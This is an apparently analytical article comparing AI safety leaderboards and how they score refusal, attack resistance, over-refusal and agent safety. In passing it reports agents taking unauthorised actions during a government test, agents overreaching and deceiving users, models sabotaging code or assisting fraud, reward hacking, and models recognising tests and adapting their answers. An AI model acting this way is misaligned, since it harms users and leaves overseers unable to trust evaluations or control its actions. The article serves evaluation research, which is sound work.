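For prompt extraction, the same method gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.11 to 0.47 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.64 to 0.95 for GPT-4o, which don't overlap. Even with 20 items, the evidence that GPT-4o resists prompt extraction better than Claude is much stronger than the evidence that Claude is safer overall.

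Related questions are another source of error. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. A model that can solve one variant can usually solve the others, so the extra variants add little information.

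LibrAI's ten adversarial sets, which probably disguise the same pool of requests in ten ways, could have this problem if LibrAI drew the same 20 requests for every set. The paper doesn't specify whether it did. If so, and if the variants were as closely related as Qiu's mathematics problems, the standard error of the safety score would rise from about 0.01 to 0.015. Separate draws from the 4,117 requests would rarely overlap, so the effect would be small.

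The choice of tasks adds a larger uncertainty. Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores on the 57 tasks have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so its average would have a standard error of about 0.02 if the tasks were a random sample of the safety tests LibrAI might have used. They aren't, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a different set of tests could reorder models whose scores are close.

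### Does safety depend on training data?

Li and colleagues suggest that safety "may depend more on the training data than other factors", the one causal conclusion they draw from the results. They calculate how similar each pair of models is across the tasks and find that models from the same organisation tend to resemble each other. They assume that such models share training data but differ in size.

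The correlation doesn't support this very well, because models from one organisation share much more than data. A developer usually has one policy on what its models should refuse, and may use similar methods to train them to follow it. Several of the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of replies to shape a model's behaviour. The caption to the paper's correlation chart lists model structure and fine-tuning, as well as training data, as possible reasons why some models differ from the rest.

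"Training data" is also ambiguous. If it includes the examples developers use to teach refusals, the claim is more plausible but much less surprising, since it then means little more than that safety training affects safety. If it means the large body of text a model learns from first, the results can't separate its effect from that of later training.

A correlation between two models also measures only how similar their patterns of strengths and weaknesses are, not how safe they are. Two models could have a perfect correlation even if one scored 0.2 lower on every task. Models from a single developer can differ by that much in safety. Of Mistral AI's two models, Mixtral 8x7B has a safety score of 0.75 and Mistral 7B has 0.55.

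The best evidence for the training-data explanation is that some models from different Chinese developers resemble each other. Li and colleagues describe a cluster of bilingual models that includes GLM, DeepSeek, Yi and Qwen. Their developers probably train on much of the same Chinese text. But they also work under the same national rules on what a chatbot may say, so similar refusals could come from those rules instead.

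The possible grading problem also matters for this chart, which places similar models next to each other. Of the 12 models with suspicious scores, 11 form one block. The block includes Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro but not its Gemma 2, and only one of DeepSeek's two models. Most models in the block have middling or low safety scores, so they may really be alike. But if LibrAI graded them differently from the rest, some of the similarity would come from the grading.

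A proper test would hold one factor fixed at a time. Researchers could give the same base model several kinds of safety training, or give the same safety training to models trained on different text, and compare the scores. Libra-Eval could run the tests for this, but the first release only compares finished products whose developers mostly keep their training data and methods private.

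## How other safety leaderboards turn tests into a ranking

Libra-Leaderboard is one of many public safety rankings. Their makers disagree about nearly every choice LibrAI made, including which failures to test, whether to combine safety with capability, and whether to average the results.

### Five benchmarks with equal weight

The ranking most like LibrAI's is HELM Safety, which Stanford researchers released a month earlier, in November 2024. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues tested 24 models on five benchmarks covering six kinds of risk: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. A model's score is the plain mean of its five results.

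Because HELM has only five benchmarks, failing one completely lowers a model's score by 0.20, compared with 0.018 for one of LibrAI's 57 tasks. Over-refusal also counts for more on HELM. One of its benchmarks is XSTest, and HELM grades both the harmless and the harmful prompts. Harmless prompts make up 250 of XSTest's 450 items, so they account for about 11% of the overall score, compared with 3.5% for over-refusal on Libra-Leaderboard.

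HELM is weaker on adversarial prompts because its score uses HarmBench's requests in their plain form. When Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models automatically disguised versions of the requests, scores fell by 26% on average and some models changed places. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 0.913 to 0.625, which put it below GPT-4o mini, which fell from 0.849 to 0.765. LibrAI's 18 adversarial tasks cover this kind of failure much better.

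Kaiyom and colleagues also had problems with LLM judges. Several candidate judges refused to grade some of the worst replies, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 73% of one difficult batch. Judges asked for JSON sometimes produced text that the software couldn't read, and a format with start and end markers worked better. LibrAI uses Claude as one of its judges and requires JSON, so it may have had both problems. HELM settled on the average of two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This makes the score less dependent on one company's model, although both judges are also in the ranking.

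HELM Safety now covers 81 models. Stanford AIMS also marks XSTest as saturated, so at least four of the five benchmarks now have that label. Even at launch, Kaiyom and colleagues warned that the top models were "still very likely to display unsafe behaviors".

### Safety and quality side by side

In June 2025 Microsoft added a safety leaderboard to Foundry, the service where its cloud customers choose and run AI models. The leaderboard ranks models by attack success rate, the share of HarmBench's prompts that draw a harmful answer (Liu, 2025, *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*). A separate chart plots this rate against each model's quality, so customers can find the safest model at a given level of quality or the best model that meets a minimum safety standard.

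The chart avoids the main difficulty with LibrAI's distance-to-optimal score, because nobody has to decide how much capability makes up for a loss of safety. But the safety ranking uses a single benchmark that doesn't test for over-refusal, so it can't detect selective refusal. Liu concedes that no open-source benchmark covers the whole of safety and that most are saturated or poorly matched to the risks they are meant to measure.

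Plotting capability against safety can also identify dangerous models. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of them are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models were far more capable than the others but about equally safe. On this chart, greater capability makes an unsafe model more concerning, whereas in LibrAI's formula it always raises the overall score.

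### Refusals weighed against helpful answers

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, runs a leaderboard called FORTRESS for risks to national security and public safety. Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart, so every model gets a risk score and an over-refusal score. Both are out of 100, and lower is better. Scale AI ranks models by risk and prints the over-refusal score in parentheses.

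*FORTRESS* (2025), the paper behind the leaderboard, gives both scores for the four models below. The last two columns show illustrative weighted averages of 100 minus each score, the first with equal weights and the second with 80% of the weight on risk.

| Model | Risk | Over-refusal | Equal weights | 80% on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 | 82 | 84 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 | 87 | 82 |
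| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 | 66 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 | 61 | 38 |

OpenAI's o1 ranks first with equal weights, and Claude ranks first when risk has more than about 69% of the weight. Either order is reasonable, since a bank that worries about leaks might prefer Claude and a chemistry teacher might prefer o1.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, using a mean that gives more weight to refusals (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). It draws on five evaluations, including a version of FORTRESS and a new test of common adversarial techniques. The index treats over-refusal much better than LibrAI's leaderboard does, because its score is designed to include harmless requests of the same kind as the harmful ones. It does not include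 capability, but a separate chart compares the two.

Artificial Analysis also narrowed its index to harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and privacy, where it depends on context. LibrAI's 57 tasks cover all of these areas. A narrower score is easier to interpret, but a hospital choosing a model may care more about privacy than about most of the harms the index includes.

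The index also ranks open and closed models together, although it tests them under different conditions. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with any filters they include, and runs open-weight models (those anyone can download) without any safety filter. The resulting ranking fairly reflects what somebody with bad intentions would face, but it is less informative for a company that plans to run an open model behind its own filter. NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both develop models, helped write the list of risks that accompanies the index.

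### Ranking by the weakest point

The same evidence can look very different when scored by average failures rather than worst ones. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes a public contest in which people attacked 50 AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. About 4% of chats led an agent to break its rules, but the attack success rate, which reflects the worst failures, was 100%.

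FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, built its AI Security Leaderboard around the second kind of measure. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way past a model's safeguards against chemical, biological or cyber misuse. An attack counts as reliable if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions. It found no reliable attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. Finding one for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300.

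Under this rule, good scores on bias or misinformation can't make up for weak safeguards against helping with weapons. FAR.AI gives another reason to look at the weakest point, which is that an attacker refused by one model can try another. Public safety therefore depends a good deal on the least protected models available. This matters more to a government than to a company that has already chosen a well-protected model.

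The dollar figure also has gaps, and FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A model that refused every request would rank as the most secure because no attack could break it. An attack that worked on half of all requests would fall below the three-quarters threshold, even if one of the answers was catastrophic. The estimates also assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's own tools. For some models, expertise increased the number of successful attacks about tenfold.

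Some scoring rules fall between an average and a minimum. HiveTrace, which ranks guardrails (filters that check a model's inputs and outputs), uses harmonic means "so easy sets cannot hide a poor result". The harmonic mean of N scores is N divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so a very low score pulls it down sharply. Nine scores of 0.95 and one of 0.10 have an ordinary average of 0.87 but a harmonic mean of 0.51.

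LibrAI could not simply adopt this. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored zero on two of the 57 tasks, and a single zero makes the harmonic mean zero. Each task has perhaps 20 items, and LibrAI may have graded at least one task wrongly, so a ranking by harmonic mean or by lowest task score would depend heavily on noise. A weakest-point rule needs thorough testing of a few important hazards, as FAR.AI did. An average is better suited to LibrAI's broad suite of small samples.

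### One result per hazard

Gray Swan, a security company that Zou co-founded, publishes results for each hazard separately. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas and reports on 78 models as of December 2026. Two of the benchmarks measure how often attacks get past the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Another measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, which researchers call reward hacking. Lower scores are better on all three.

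| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Here the order is the same in every column, so an average would preserve it, but would hide that Gemini 4 Neon is about twice as likely as Astra to fail on biological misuse and ten times as likely to cheat. Readers who want a single winner have to weigh the hazards themselves and allow for missing results, since Gray Swan lists 16 results for Astra and eight for Neon.

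Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which guards against data contamination better than LibrAI's use of published datasets. But nobody outside Gray Swan can check those items for faults like the ones that seem to affect two of LibrAI's tasks. LibrAI's plan to publish each round's items after the round would have been a reasonable compromise.

### Agents that act on dangerous requests

Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, published its first ranking of agent safety on 3 December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena picked 735 requests that a model should refuse from 180,000 real conversations. The requests concern cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Fifteen open-weight models each received every request five times, with tools but no internet connection, and another model judged whether they had helped.

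On average, the agents complied in about 15% of runs. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small complied in 3.6% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. When Arena counted a request as a failure if the agent complied in any of the five tries, the average rose to 28.8% and M3.1 Flash's rate rose to 68.3%.

If M3.1 Flash had an independent 44.2% chance of complying on each run, at least one of five tries would succeed about 95% of the time. The real figure is much lower, so the model must refuse some requests fairly consistently and often comply with others. Retrying still helps an attacker a good deal, and LibrAI's pass rates don't account for it.

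Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases the agent eventually refused but had already used a tool. Some of those actions may have been harmless, such as opening a file to see what was in it, but a grader who reads only the final reply would mark all of them as safe.

All of Arena's requests call for a refusal, so an agent that did nothing would rank first. The older AgentHarm benchmark avoids this by pairing each harmful task with a harmless counterpart, according to Princeton HAL's *AgentHarm Benchmark*. *SafeArena* grades web-browsing agents on four levels, from refusing immediately to completing the harmful task, which separates agents that try the task and fail from those that complete it.

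Arena hasn't yet tested closed models, so its ranking can't show whether open ones are less safe. Other evidence conflicts. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models fared worst as agents, while *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* found open and closed models generally similar in safety. Differences in the hazards and models tested could easily explain the conflicting results.

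### The dispute over a single number

Critics of aggregate scores object first that averaging can hide a serious failure. A model that failed one of LibrAI's tasks completely and passed the other 56 would have a safety score of 0.98, above the actual leader's 0.90, even if the failed task was the only one about weapons. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* recommends counting severity as well as likelihood, as Yu and colleagues do. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* suggests that developers publish attack success rates for each family of attacks with every release, and hold back a model that has got worse on the most important ones. Snyk and Cisco have a commercial interest because they sell security products, but averaging can hide failures regardless.

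The second objection is that refusing bad requests in a chat is weak evidence of how a model behaves as an agent. The strongest evidence for this comes from tests in which nobody asked for anything harmful. In June 2026, Singapore AISI (2026), a government safety institute, reported tests with its Korean counterpart on whether agents leak data during ordinary work. None of the three agents was fully correct and fully safe across all scenarios. They often finished the job but opened information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong people. The institutes concluded that capability and data safety should be evaluated separately.

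GPT-5.6 Sol did very well on FAR.AI's leaderboard. In August 2026, however, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that agents running on this model and on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the open internet during a British government cybersecurity test. Most of the incidents involved Mythos 5. The two results don't conflict, because resisting a malicious user and staying within the limits of a task are different abilities, but someone who saw only one result could misjudge how safe the model is.

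METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe experiments in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. Both sources establish that such failures happen, though neither gives a rate for everyday use. None of LibrAI's four task types tests for these failures. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) reports rates of unsafe behaviour in tasks that offer an opportunity for it, ranging from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for o3-mini.

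A third objection is that models can recognise a test and adapt their answers. OpenAI has found that its newer models increasingly do this, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news digest, in December 2026. The Singapore and Korean institutes also saw agents behave as if they knew the setting was simulated. This could change the ranking as well as inflate the scores, because there is no reason to expect every model to become more careful by the same amount, and the models best at spotting tests may gain the most. LibrAI's short, well-known prompts should be among the easiest to recognise. Separate scores don't solve this, because a model can recognise any kind of test.

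Defenders reply that without a rough summary there would often be no comparison at all. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and others had used only 12 to evaluate the leading models by March 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but that testing for responsible AI is still not keeping up. A buyer without a research team can't read 57 task scores for each of 26 models, and somebody will summarise them anyway.

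They also argue that a public ranking puts pressure on developers. FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a known defence that some competitor already uses, and suggests that governments could require a minimum standard when they buy AI systems. The argument about pressure is plausible, especially for a test of specific safeguards. A ranking based on a broad average may push developers toward the wrong improvements, because an easy improvement on a minor task can raise the score as much as a difficult one on a dangerous task.

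The last defence of an overall score is that the component scores remain visible, though this helps only people who look at them. LibrAI's website shows its component scores, and *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) reports results for ten domains alongside mean scores that range from 52.4% to 86.2%.

A summary can also be a grade instead of a decimal. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives grades such as "Poor" and warns of substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts and errors by the grader. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has experts give letter grades to eight companies, with a breakdown by domain. Grades would suit Libra-Leaderboard, whose top three are too close to separate reliably.

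A published score needs a date and a test version, whatever the leaderboard's format. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) score models separately on direct attacks and agent scenarios. In the May 2026 update, the score of one of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models fell from 91 to 73. The model was a fixed build, so the test had most likely changed.

| Leaderboard | What it measures | How it combines results | Over-refusal |
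|---|---|---|---|
| Libra-Leaderboard | 57 safety tasks, plus capability | Average for safety, then distance from perfect marks on both | About 3.5% of the safety score |
| HELM Safety | Five benchmarks | Plain mean | Part of one benchmark |
| Microsoft Foundry | HarmBench attack success, plus quality | Ranks by attack success; separate chart against quality | Not measured |
| FORTRESS | Security and public safety risks | Ranks by risk | Shown beside the risk score |
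| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Widely condemned harms | Mean weighted towards refusals | Part of the score |
| AI Security Leaderboard | Cost of reliably defeating safeguards | Cheapest successful attack | Not counted |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas | Separate results | Not among the main benchmarks |
| Arena agent safety | Compliance with 735 dangerous requests | Average over runs, and over five tries | Not counted |
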